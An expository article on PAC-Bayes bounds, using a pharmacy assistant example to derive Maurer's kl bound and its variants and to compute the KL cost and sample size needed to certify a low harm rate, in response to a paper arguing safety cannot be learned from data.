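# PAC-Bayes bounds and the KL cost of learning a safe hypothesis from a small prior probability

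## Learning from samples, priors and the meaning of "safe"

PAC-Bayes bounds are theorems in statistical learning theory, the study of how well performance on a sample of data predicts performance on new data. When a learner picks a rule, or a weighted mixture of rules, because it did well on a sample, a PAC-Bayes bound gives an upper limit on its error on new data. The limit is lower when the pick did well on a large sample, and higher the further the learner has moved from a weighting of the rules set before seeing the data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, traces the phrase to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant and explains that, with high probability over the draw of the sample, the error of the learned rule is approximately the correct value, which was zero in Valiant's setting.

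The theory dates from the late 1990s. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) tied performance on new data to the volume of a sphere that fits inside the set of rules consistent with all the data, according to Shawe-Taylor's later summary in the slides *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds*. *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) proved one guarantee for any prior weighting of a countable list of rules, and another for picking a rule at random from a subset of them. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) extended random picking to arbitrary weightings, which introduced the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence into the bound.

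Much of the recent interest in PAC-Bayes bounds comes from neural networks, where they help explain why a trained network works on data it wasn't trained on. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) uses the bounds as part of an argument that no finite amount of data can make an AI system safe. The argument depends on the meanings of several ordinary-sounding words, especially "prior" and "safe", and a single example is enough to make those meanings clear.

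### A policy and its test

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about medicines. The chain collects 1,000 questions, runs the assistant on each, and has a pharmacist mark every answer harmful or harmless. The assistant follows a *policy*, which maps inputs to outputs. Learning theory uses the broader term *hypothesis*, written h, for any rule, classifier or policy that a learner might adopt. Changing the assistant's weights gives a different h.

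The pharmacist's mark is the *loss*, which is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The theory also allows values in between, so a mildly bad answer could score 0.2. The *empirical risk*, L̂(h), is the average loss over the n cases in the sample. If 4 answers out of 1,000 are harmful, L̂(h) is 0.004. The *risk*, L(h), is the expected loss on a fresh question, or the share of the assistant's answers that would be harmful over an endless run of questions. Nobody observes the risk, so it has to be inferred from L̂(h).

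That inference needs an assumption about where the questions came from. The standard assumption is that they are independent draws from a fixed probability distribution D, and that the fresh questions also come from D. L(h) therefore describes the assistant's behaviour only on D. If the chain tests in summer and a flu epidemic later changes what people ask, or if some customers start trying to trick the assistant, the old L(h) may be a poor guide to the harm that follows.

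For a single policy that the chain fixed before the test, the sample can mislead only through bad luck. A policy with a risk of 0.003 answers 1,000 independent questions without harm with probability 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a policy with a higher risk has a smaller chance. So if a tester concludes that the risk is at most 0.003 whenever all 1,000 answers are harmless, the conclusion will be wrong for at most about one sample in twenty. This method has *confidence* 1−δ with δ = 0.05, where δ is the largest probability, over the draw of the sample, that the method yields a false bound. The bound it produces, here 0.003, is called a *certificate*.

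This calculation no longer holds when a learner chooses the policy after looking at the results. Suppose the chain tries out 1,000 policies, each with a risk of 0.003. About 50 will pass the test with a clean record by luck, and the chain would choose one of them and wrongly take its record as evidence of safety. A learner therefore needs a bound that holds for all the candidates at once. For a finite list of M candidates, Alquier shows that a term in ln M is enough to account for the choice. But the weights of a neural network are real numbers, so the list of candidates is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds deal with this by replacing ln M with a KL divergence between two distributions over hypotheses.

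### Priors and posteriors

Those two distributions are the prior P and the posterior Q. *Integral Probability Metrics PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Amit, Moran and colleagues, 2022) defines a *prior* as any probability distribution over hypotheses that does not depend on the sample, and a *posterior* as any such distribution that may depend on it. These definitions require less than the same terms do in Bayesian statistics.

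To a Bayesian, the prior expresses a belief about which hypothesis is true, and the posterior must be proportional to the likelihood (the probability of the observed data under a hypothesis) times the prior (*A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning*, 2019). PAC-Bayes theory drops both requirements. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, stresses that the guarantee holds without any assumption that the prior is true. The pharmacy chain could choose a prior that favours policies which answer in rhyme. If no good policy answers in rhyme, the bound will be loose, perhaps too loose to be useful, but it will still be valid. However, the chain may not adjust the prior after seeing the pharmacist's marks on the sample used to compute the bound.

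The posterior is equally free. The guarantee covers every Q simultaneously, so the learner can reach Q by gradient descent, by hand or by any other method. McAllester did show that, for a finite set of hypotheses, the Q with the lowest bound has a shape familiar to Bayesians. It reweights the prior by an exponential factor,

Q(h) ∝ P(h) · exp(−β L̂(h)),

where a larger β shifts more weight towards hypotheses that did well on the sample. A learner that ends up with some other Q still gets a guarantee, only a higher number.

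Using a posterior Q means picking a policy at random from Q each time a question arrives. The bounds limit its risk, L(Q), which is the average of L(h) under Q. Two posteriors can have the same average even if one includes a much more harmful policy. For example, a posterior that gives 99% of its probability to policies with zero risk and 1% to a policy that harms every second customer has a risk of 0.005, the same as a posterior that gives all its probability to one policy with a risk of 0.005.

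### KL divergence

The KL divergence of Q from P is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between them:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h) / P(h) ),

with an integral in place of the sum when the hypotheses form a continuum. It is zero when Q and P are the same and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is ln 2, about 0.693 nats.

Take just two policies. The cautious one refers doubtful questions to a pharmacist, and the bold one answers everything. Before the test, the chain's prior gives the cautious policy a probability of 0.01 and the bold one 0.99. The test goes badly for the bold policy, and the chain moves to a posterior of 0.9 on cautious and 0.1 on bold. Then

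KL(Q‖P) = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.99) = 4.05 − 0.23 = 3.82 nats,

or about 5.5 bits. Nearly all of it comes from the cautious policy, whose probability went up ninetyfold. Swapping the two distributions gives a different number, 2.22 nats. The divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, since the way there and the way back have different lengths. Two further cases show how different they can be.

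| Prior P (cautious, bold) | Posterior Q (cautious, bold) | KL(Q‖P), nats | KL(P‖Q), nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.99 | 0.9, 0.1 | 3.82 | 2.22 |
| 0.01, 0.99 | 1, 0 | 4.61 | infinite |
| 0, 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | infinite | 2.30 |

PAC-Bayes bounds use KL(Q‖P), the third column. This divergence stays finite, at ln 100 or 4.61 nats, when the learner drops the bold policy altogether. But it is infinite if the posterior gives any probability to a policy that had none under the prior. With a prior of 0 on the cautious policy, for example, even a posterior of one in a billion on it makes KL(Q‖P) infinite.

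The KL divergence is infinite if Q gives positive probability to any set of hypotheses to which P gives none. If there is no such set, Q is called *absolutely continuous* with respect to P, and the divergence can be finite. Amit and colleagues count this requirement as a limitation of KL-based bounds, and it affects ordinary cases. A prior with a smooth density over a network's weights gives probability zero to each exact setting of them, so a posterior that puts all its probability on a single trained network has infinite divergence from that prior, however good the network is. A posterior that spreads its probability over a small neighbourhood of the same network can have a finite divergence.

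### Safe sets and three kinds of guarantee

When the loss measures harm, the *safe set* S contains the hypotheses with zero risk. The *ε-safe set* contains those with risk at most ε; Yao defines a set of the same form over policy parameters. With ε = 0.001, the pharmacy's ε-safe policies are those that give a harmful answer to at most one question in a thousand, on average over D.

The limits of the test apply to both sets. A policy that would give a lethal answer to a question with zero probability under D still belongs to S, and so does a policy whose harmful answers the pharmacist would always mistakenly mark harmless. The learner cannot list the members of S, because membership depends on the true risk. It can list the policies with no harmful answers in the sample, which include the members of S and every unsafe policy that happened to get questions it could answer without harm.

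Someone who calls the assistant "guaranteed safe" after 1,000 harmless answers might mean any of three things.

*Zero risk* means that the policy is in S. This statement involves no probability, and clean tests alone cannot establish it. A policy that does harm once in a million questions passes 1,000 of them with probability 99.9%. To establish zero risk, the chain would need something besides the marks, such as a proof from the way the policy works or knowledge that rules out small nonzero risks.

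A *certificate* is a guarantee that the risk is at most ε, with confidence 1−δ. Alquier gives the example of a rule whose error is at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99. The probability is over the random draw of the sample. Once the chain has its 1,000 marks, the assistant's risk either is or isn't below 0.003, and the 95% describes how often the method succeeds. PAC-Bayes bounds give this kind of guarantee for the average risk L(Q).

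*A high Bayesian probability* means that, given the data, the policy is in S with a probability of, say, 95%. Most people would probably like to hear this, but it requires a prior that somebody actually believes. Suppose the chain knows that its assistant's risk is either zero or exactly 0.003. If the prior probability of zero risk is 0.5, 1,000 harmless answers raise it to 1/(1 + 0.05), about 95%. If the prior probability is 0.01, the same answers raise it to only 17%.

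Both of these cases have the same certificate, a risk of at most 0.003 at 95% confidence. In this example, the Bayesian figure under even odds also happens to be 95%. This is unfortunate because it encourages people to read a confidence level as the probability that the system is safe.

### The claim about learning safety

Yao's argument, in the broad form suggested by the paper's results on the scarcity of safe policies, is that a learner cannot acquire safety from data. If the prior gives the safe set almost no probability, any posterior that concentrates on that set has an enormous KL divergence from the prior, and an infinite one if the prior probability is exactly zero. On this argument, no finite sample can make up for such a divergence.

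The theorem covers only a prior probability of exactly zero, but Yao supports that premise partly with a count in which safe policies are a tiny but positive fraction of all policies. Yao's wording also mixes the three kinds of guarantee. The summary, "A finite dataset cannot provide enough evidence to overcome an unbiased prior", is phrased in Bayesian terms, the inequality behind the proof yields certificates, and the proof's conclusion concerns a risk of exactly zero.

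The second sentence of the broad claim also does not follow from the first. A large KL divergence raises the PAC-Bayes upper bound on the risk, but the learned policy's risk can still be low.

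## The PAC-Bayes inequality and its proof

A learner that picks from a list of M policies needs an extra term in ln M, because each policy on the list is another chance for a lucky record. The chances needn't count equally. van Erven (2014), in *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*, gives each hypothesis h on a countable list its own share P(h) of the total failure probability δ, where the shares add up to 1. The bound for h then fails with probability at most P(h)δ, and the probability that any bound on the list fails is at most the sum of these, which is δ. This is the *union bound*. For a loss between 0 and 1 it gives, for all h at once,

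L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n ).

These shares are the prior. If they all equal 1/M, the bound again contains ln M. Unequal shares lower the bound for some policies and raise it for others, so the pharmacy chain should give large shares to the policies it expects to end up with.

The union bound breaks down on a continuum of hypotheses, where ln(1/P(h)) may be infinite for every h. It is also crude when many hypotheses behave almost alike, because it counts a thousand near-copies of one policy as a thousand separate chances for the sample to be misleading. PAC-Bayes avoids both problems by bounding the average risk under a posterior Q, with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln(1/P(h)). When Q puts all its probability on a single h from a countable list, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)) and the two approaches agree.

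### The statement

The theorem compares two error rates as if they were the biases of two coins. For coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, the KL divergence between single tosses is

kl(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)).

Small letters mark this divergence between coins, and capitals the divergence between distributions over hypotheses. Now take a loss between 0 and 1, a sample of n ≥ 8 independent cases and a prior P chosen without looking at them. With probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

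kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n,

where L̂(Q) is the average of L̂(h) under Q. Alquier credits a first version to Matthias Seeger and John Langford. Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, proved the version above.

After the test, the chain knows everything in this inequality except L(Q). To get an upper limit on L(Q), it starts with q = L̂(Q) and raises q until kl(L̂(Q)‖q) reaches the right-hand side. This is called inverting kl, and a computer can do it quickly. Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025) use bounds of this type in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* to certify control policies in locomotion tasks. They chose kl-based bounds on the grounds that these are tighter than the alternatives when nothing more is known about the data distribution.

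### The proof

The proof begins with a fact about any two distributions P and Q, in which the sample plays no part. For any function f of the hypothesis for which the averages below are finite,

E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f],

where E_Q and E_P are averages under Q and P. This is the *change-of-measure inequality*, due in its general form to Donsker and Varadhan. To prove it, reweight the prior by e^f to get a new distribution R(h) = P(h) e^f(h) / E_P[e^f]. Writing out the definition of the divergence gives

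KL(Q‖R) = KL(Q‖P) − E_Q[f] + ln E_P[e^f].

A KL divergence is never negative, and moving E_Q[f] to the other side completes the argument.

Now let f(h) be n · kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)), which is large when the record of h is a bad guide to its risk. The inequality becomes

E_Q[ n · kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln Z, where Z = E_P[ exp( n · kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) ) ].

This step makes the result hold for every Q, because Z depends on the sample and the prior but not on Q. If Z is small for a given sample, the inequality is useful for all posteriors at once.

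Z is large for samples in which policies with a good deal of prior probability have misleading records. Its average over samples is a double average, taken first over hypotheses drawn from P and then over samples. If P does not depend on the sample, we can swap the order, averaging over samples for each fixed hypothesis h and then over hypotheses drawn from P. This swap is the step that requires P to be independent of the sample. If the chain had adjusted the prior to the pharmacist's marks, we could not make this swap, and the rest of the calculation would fail.

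For a fixed h, the record is just n independent losses with mean L(h). Suppose each loss is 0 or 1 and write L for L(h). The probability of exactly k harmful answers is

C(n,k) · L^k · (1−L)^(n−k),

where C(n,k) counts the ways to place k harmful answers among n. For the same k, the exponential in Z equals

(k/n)^k · (1−k/n)^(n−k) / [ L^k · (1−L)^(n−k) ].

L cancels out in the product of these two expressions. The average is therefore the sum over k of C(n,k) · (k/n)^k · (1−k/n)^(n−k), which depends only on n. A policy that harms one customer in a million contributes the same amount as one that harms every second customer. Maurer uses Stirling's formula to show that the sum is at most 2√n when n is at least 8. For n = 10,000, his sharper bound gives about 127, compared with 200 for 2√n. He also uses convexity to show that losses between 0 and 1 give an average no larger than 0-or-1 losses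 with the same mean.

Since Z is nonnegative and its average is at most 2√n, Markov's inequality implies that Z exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. So with probability at least 1−δ, ln Z is at most ln(2√n/δ). Whether this bound holds depends only on the sample the chain has drawn, not on the posterior chosen afterward.

What remains is on the left-hand side, where Q still averages the divergences of individual hypotheses. The function kl is convex in its two arguments together, so the divergence between the averages is no larger than the average of the divergences:

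kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ E_Q[ kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) ].

Dividing by n gives the theorem.

Maurer considers Markov's inequality the loosest step. The earlier version of the bound had ln(2n) where his has ln(2√n), and it divided by n−1. He calls the improvement "not spectacular", but it looks better as a gain in confidence. With n = 10,000, a bound that used to have a failure probability of 1/100 now has one below 1/10,000. He also shows that for 0-or-1 losses, the average in the proof is never below √n for policies that are neither always harmful nor always harmless, so removing the logarithm of n would require a different proof.

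The proof uses the independence of the cases only in the calculation for a fixed h, and a weaker condition is enough there. *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales (2011)* gives the same inequality for cases that depend on earlier ones, provided that the expected loss of the next case, given everything so far, stays the same. For example, the chain could accept questions from customers who had read the earlier answers, if reading them didn't change how likely the next answer was to do harm.

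### McAllester's square root

Few people can invert kl in their heads. A simpler formula comes from Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p−q)². Putting it into the theorem and taking the square root gives

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / 2n ).

This bound has the same form as McAllester's 1999 bound, with better constants. Under the root, Alquier's statement of the original has ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8 instead of ln(2√n/δ), and 2n−1 instead of 2n.

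Suppose the chain tests on n = 10,000 questions and ends up with a posterior whose empirical risk is 0.02. Let KL(Q‖P) be 50 nats and δ be 0.05. Then ln(2√n/δ) = ln 4,000 = 8.29, and the right-hand side of the theorem is 58.29/10,000 = 0.00583. The square-root form gives

0.02 + √(0.00583/2) = 0.02 + 0.054 = 0.074.

Inverting kl gives 0.039, since

kl(0.02‖0.039) = 0.02 ln(0.02/0.039) + 0.98 ln(0.98/0.961) = −0.01336 + 0.01919 = 0.00583.

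The sample, prior and posterior are the same in both calculations, but the margin above the empirical risk shrinks from 0.054 to 0.019. The difference arises because the share of heads varies less when heads are rare. Over 10,000 tosses, its standard deviation is 0.005 for a fair coin but only 0.0014 for a coin that lands heads with probability 0.02. Pinsker's inequality gives a margin based on the fair coin's variance, whatever the actual risk. With an empirical risk of 0.5, this would lose almost nothing, and both forms would give 0.554. But policies that anybody would consider safe have risks near zero, where the square-root bound is loosest.

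A refined version of Pinsker's inequality, which Amit and colleagues apply to bounds of this type, recovers much of the loss. With b for the right-hand side of the theorem, it gives

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √(2 L̂(Q) b) + 2b,

or 0.047 in the pharmacy case. The term under the root now has L̂(Q) as a factor, so it disappears when the record is clean.

### Catoni's form and its parameter

Nothing in the proof depends on kl in particular. Alquier reports a general theorem by Germain and colleagues in which any convex function of the two rates can take its place, with the logarithm of that function's own exponential average in place of ln(2√n). Olivier Catoni's bound corresponds to the function

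−ln( 1 − (1−e^(−c)) L ) − c L̂,

where c is a positive number. For losses of 0 or 1 its exponential average is exactly 1, whose logarithm is zero, and so the term in n drops out. Solving for L(Q) gives

L(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −c L̂(Q) − (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ) ] / (1 − e^(−c)).

The free parameter c sets how heavily the bound weights a bad record relative to a high divergence. When the bound is small, it is roughly a weighted sum of L̂(Q) and (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n. The weights are about 1.05 and 10.5 when c = 0.1, and about 5.03 and 1.01 when c = 5, so a larger c puts more weight on the record and less on the divergence. In the pharmacy case, the bound is 0.076 at c = 0.1, 0.101 at c = 5, and 0.038 at the best value, c = 0.66.

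The choice of c also affects which posterior has the lowest bound. That posterior is the prior reweighted by exp(−c n L̂(h)), which is the exponential reweighting from the previous section with β = cn. Alquier points out that a poor choice of c gives a learner who uses this posterior both a worse certificate and worse-performing policies.

The chain can't choose the c that gives the lowest bound after seeing the marks, because the theorem covers only a c fixed in advance. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, call two published results incorrect for assuming that such a parameter can be optimised "for free". The chain can instead list k values beforehand and replace ln(1/δ) by ln(k/δ), which is the union bound again. With ten values on the list, one of them 0.66, the pharmacy's bound rises only from 0.0379 to 0.0384. The kl form does not have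 this problem. For any L above L̂, kl(L̂‖L) is the largest value that Catoni's function takes as c varies, so inverting kl amounts to using the best c after seeing the marks, which the extra ln(2√n) in the bound allows.

McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, prefers a simpler and slightly looser relative of Catoni's bound,

L(Q) ≤ [ L̂(Q) + λ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n ] / (1 − 1/(2λ)),

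with λ above ½ and again fixed before the sample. Banerjee and Montúfar derive it from Catoni's bound, with λ = 1/c. It has the advantage that a person can see at a glance what each extra nat costs.

| Form of the bound | Limit on L(Q) for n = 10,000, L̂(Q) = 0.02, KL = 50, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Square root, 1999 constants | 0.085 |
| Square root, with ln(2√n/δ) | 0.074 |
| Refined Pinsker | 0.047 |
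| Linear, λ = 2 | 0.041 |
| Inverted kl | 0.039 |
| Catoni, c = 0.66 fixed in advance | 0.038 |

The spread in the table shows that a high PAC-Bayes number can result from the choice of formula, not just from the policy. More than half of the 0.085 in the top row comes from that choice.

### A clean record

When no policy with any probability under Q did harm in the sample, L̂(Q) is zero and kl has a simple form, kl(0‖q) = −ln(1−q). The theorem can then be solved exactly:

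L(Q) ≤ 1 − exp( −[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n ).

For small values this is almost the same as [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n. With n = 10,000 and a KL divergence of 50 nats, as before, zero observed loss gives a limit of 0.0058, compared with 0.054 from the square-root form. Doubling the sample roughly halves the limit from the exact formula but lowers the square-root limit by only about 30%.

If the learner has learned nothing, Q is the same as P and the divergence is zero. With 1,000 harmless answers, the bound then gives a limit of 0.0071 with 95% confidence. The direct calculation from the same marks, for a single policy that the chain had fixed in advance, gave 0.003. The difference comes from the 2√n in the proof, which is part of what the bound needs to hold for all posteriors at once.

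A prior chosen after the test can make the formula give a false limit. Suppose there are a million policies, each with a risk of 0.01. The probability that a given policy answers 1,000 questions without harm is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.000043, so about 43 of them will have clean records. If the chain picks one of these and then uses a prior that puts all its probability on it, the divergence is zero and the formula gives a limit of 0.0071, which is below the policy's actual risk. A prior chosen before the test that gives every policy equal probability makes the divergence ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats and raises the limit to 0.021, which is above the actual risk.

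A bound of 1 or more on a loss that can't exceed 1 is *vacuous*. Alquier gives the example of a small network with 1,000,100 weights, each either −1 or +1, that classifies 10,000 training images perfectly. If the prior gives every such network equal probability, the divergence for a single network is about 693,000 nats, and the square-root form bounds its error rate by 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58, apparently an arithmetic error, but both bounds are vacuous.) The exact formula stays below 1 whenever the divergence is finite, so its bound is not vacuous by this definition, but here it is within 10⁻³⁰ of 1 and has no practical use.

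### What the theorem does not assert

A high divergence is not evidence of a high risk. The kl form limits L(Q) from both sides, since a true risk far below the empirical risk would also make kl large. In the pharmacy case, where the divergence is 50 nats, L(Q) lies between 0.0084 and 0.039. With the same record and a divergence of 500 nats, the range would be 0.0006 to 0.10. The range widens in both directions, but the policies may be just as good as before. With a clean record, the lower end is zero whatever the divergence. So nobody can use this theorem to show that a learner has failed, and on some problems the bound is useless even though learners do well.

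The theorem bounds the average loss over policies drawn at random from Q, but a company usually deploys a single policy, which could be much worse than the average. Alquier gives a related bound for a single draw, which replaces the average KL(Q‖P) with the logarithm of Q/P at the policy drawn. It holds with high probability over both the sample and the draw, but only for one fixed rule for choosing Q, not for all posteriors at once. Another option is to combine the policies by a vote. For a convex loss, the averaged prediction does no worse than the policies do on average, but this guarantee doesn't extend to a loss that is either 0 or 1, which isn't convex. McAllester notes that in practice people often use the policy at the centre of Q, which the theorem does not cover.

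L(Q) is also an average over questions, so a bound of 0.039 still allows every answer about children's doses to be harmful if such questions make up less than 3.9% of the total.

The bound reflects the size of a harm only up to a limit, because the proof needs a loss with a known maximum. McAllester suggests capping a loss that has none. If the chain measured harm in days of illness and capped it at 30, a death would count the same as a month of illness. Banerjee and Montúfar give versions for unbounded losses, but these require assumptions about how often extreme values occur, and that frequency is usually unknown for rare disasters.

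When KL(Q‖P) is infinite, the theorem's upper bound is infinite too, so it holds for good and bad policies alike. The change-of-measure inequality, on which the rest of the proof depends, is already vacuous, so the later steps give no information about the risk. In this case the chain has no certificate from this prior, but it may be able to get one from another prior or another theorem. For instance, Amit and colleagues prove bounds that use other distances between P and Q and stay finite in such cases, but these bounds require further assumptions about the learning problem.

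Finally, a certificate gives no information about whether the learner could have done better. Alquier separates *empirical* bounds, which the chain can compute from its marks, from *oracle* bounds, which compare the learner with the best posterior available. One oracle bound covers the learner that reweights the prior by exp(−β L̂(h)), with β fixed in advance. For losses between 0 and 1, its risk, averaged over samples, is at most the smallest value over all Q of

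L(Q) + β/(8n) + KL(Q‖P)/β.

This expression contains true risks, so nobody can compute it for a real assistant. It does show that learning is guaranteed to go well on average if some posterior has a low risk and a divergence from the prior that is small compared with β, and β is small compared with n.

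## The KL cost of concentrating on a small set

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants a posterior Q that puts nearly all its probability on the safe set S, and the prior P gave S very little. The minimum possible KL(Q‖P), which is the *KL cost* of S, depends only on the prior probability p = P(S) and the posterior probability 1−η = Q(S).

### The smallest possible divergence

If P(S) = p and Q(S) = 1−η, with 1−η at least p, then

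KL(Q‖P) ≥ kl(1−η‖p),

where kl is the divergence between two coins from the previous section. To prove this, split the move from P to Q into two parts: how much probability S gets as a whole, and how the probability is spread within S and within its complement, U. For a policy h in S,

Q(h)/P(h) = [(1−η)/p] · [Q(h|S)/P(h|S)],

and for a policy in U the first factor is η/(1−p). Taking logarithms and averaging under Q gives an exact identity,

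KL(Q‖P) = kl(1−η‖p) + (1−η) · KL(Q_S‖P_S) + η · KL(Q_U‖P_U),

where the subscripts mean "conditioned on that set". The last two terms are never negative, which proves the lemma.

Both terms are zero when Q is proportional to P within each set. The posterior with the smallest KL divergence therefore multiplies the prior probability of every safe policy by (1−η)/p and that of every unsafe policy by η/(1−p). The inequality also holds when 1−η is below p. When 1−η is above p, the minimum KL divergence increases with the probability Q gives to S, so a posterior that gives S more than 1−η can't have a smaller divergence.

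In the earlier example with two policies, raising the probability of the cautious one from 0.01 to 0.9 gave a KL divergence of 3.82 nats. By the lemma, this is the smallest possible KL divergence for any posterior that puts 0.9 of its probability on a set with a prior probability of 0.01, whether the set has one member or infinitely many.

When η = 0, the minimum KL divergence is ln(1/p). Conditioning the prior on S achieves this minimum. It sets the probability of every unsafe policy to zero and divides the probability of each safe policy by p. In bits, the minimum is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach p. It is 1,000 bits (693 nats) for a set with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and about 20 bits (13.8 nats) for a set with prior probability one in a million.

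### What a fixed budget allows

The lemma also works in reverse. Suppose the chain can afford a divergence of K nats and wants to know how much probability it could put on S. Write q for Q(S). Expanding kl gives

kl(q‖p) = q ln(1/p) + (1−q) ln(1/(1−p)) − H(q),

where H(q) = −q ln q − (1−q) ln(1−q) is the entropy of a coin with bias q. The middle term is at least zero and the entropy is at most ln 2, so K is at least q ln(1/p) − ln 2. Rearranging,

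Q(S) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves this inequality in bits, where ln 2 becomes 1, and gives an example in which it is tight. The example compares a uniform distribution over 2N items with one that gives half of the items a total probability of only 1/N. As N grows, the right-hand side approaches ½, the share the uniform distribution gives to that half.

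With a budget of 50 nats and a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the chain can put at most 7.3% of its posterior on S. With a prior probability of one in a million, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.7, which is no restriction, since 13.8 nats is enough to put the whole posterior on S.

*Learners that Use Little Information* instead applies the inequality to an improbable set that is bad, made up of pairs of a sample and a hypothesis in which the record misrepresents the risk. If a learner's output carries little information about its sample, such pairs must be rare. A tight limit on that information therefore makes the learner unlikely to reach any improbable set, including a set of unsafe policies with lucky records. If the limit is loose enough for the learner to reach an improbable safe set, the learner could also have reached an equally improbable set of these unsafe policies, so the bound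 has to allow for that.

### One safe policy or many

The chain might prefer to pick one member of S and deploy it. The cost is then

ln(1/P(h)) = ln(1/p) + ln(1/P(h|S)),

and the second term is the extra price of being choosy within S. If S consists of a million equally weighted policies with a total prior probability of one in a million, a single policy costs 27.6 nats, twice the cost of the whole set. Under a smooth prior over real-valued weights, the extra price is infinite. The extra term is negligible only when one policy has nearly all of the prior probability of S. Spreading over S doesn't raise the risk either, because every member has a risk of zero.

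McAllester pointed out this advantage for posteriors spread over exponentially many models with similar error rates. Neural networks are an extreme case, because a huge number of weight settings compute the same function. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) calculate how much this redundancy helps. Their simplest case is a one-hidden-layer network in which each weight takes one of a fixed number of values.

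For example, suppose such a network has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 16 possible values per weight, and a small network with ten hidden units would be enough for the task. Under a uniform prior, a posterior concentrated on one exact setting of the large network's 101,000 weights has a KL divergence of 101,000 · ln 16, or about 280,000 nats. But the large network computes the same function as the small one whenever ten of its units copy the small network's units and the other 990 have outgoing weights of zero, whatever their incoming weights are. This fixes only 2,000 weights, so a posterior spread evenly over all these settings has a KL divergence of at most 2,000 · ln 16, or about 5,500 nats.

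### The sample size for a given cost

To see what these costs mean in marked answers, take a posterior entirely on S with a clean record. The formula for zero empirical risk gives a limit of 0.01 with δ = 0.05 as soon as

−n ln(0.99) ≥ ln(1/p) + ln(2√n/0.05).

The sample size n is on both sides, but it is easy to solve for numerically.

| Prior probability of S | KL cost, nats | Cases needed for a limit of 0.01 |
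|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 693 |
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 1,416 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 2,123 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ | 693 | 69,890 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 693,147 | 68.97 million |

The chain needs 693 cases even if the prior already puts all its probability on S. The required sample grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so each thousandfold drop in the prior probability of S adds about 700 cases. Even at a prior probability of one in a million, the pharmacist has to mark only 1,430 extra cases.

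The same calculation gives the smallest prior probability p for which a sample of a given size is large enough. With 10,000 clean answers and a target risk of 0.01, ln(1/p) can be as large as 92 nats, which corresponds to a prior probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰. The bound becomes weak only when ln(1/p) is comparable with n. If the two are equal, the limit on the risk is above 0.63, and for a target of 0.01, ln(1/p) has to stay below roughly n/100. Sets small enough to cause this problem are easy to describe, as the last row of the table shows. The set in that row requires 69 million marked answers, which a company with a large product might collect if it could mark them automatically. The calculation does not establish whether the safe policies of a real system have a prior probability anywhere near 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. If their prior probability is zero, the bound gives no finite sample size.

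The required sample size depends far more on the limit than on the prior probability p. For p = 10⁻⁶, lowering the limit from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the sample size from 2,123 to about 22,500. Lowering p tenfold while keeping the limit at 0.01 adds only about 235.

The same logarithm appears in bounds older than PAC-Bayes. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) restates Valiant's result for a finite list of M hypotheses, one of which is correct. With probability at least 1−δ, every hypothesis on the list that fits all n cases has an error of at most (ln M + ln(1/δ))/n. If one policy in a list of a million is safe and the prior is uniform, ln M equals ln(1/p), and 1,682 cases are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% with δ = 0.05. Alquier notes that such a guarantee is useful as long as M is no larger than exp(n).

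The choice of constants hardly changes these values. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a one-line proof of the kl bound with n+1 in place of Maurer's 2√n. Using n+1 raises the value in the 10⁻⁶ row from 2,123 to 2,450, and the value in the 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ row by less than 1%.

### Searching and learning

Yao is much more pessimistic, estimating that for a network with a million parameters, it would take about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ random starting points to have a real chance of hitting the safe set. If we read that as a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, it corresponds to the last row of the table, where the bound requires 69 million cases.

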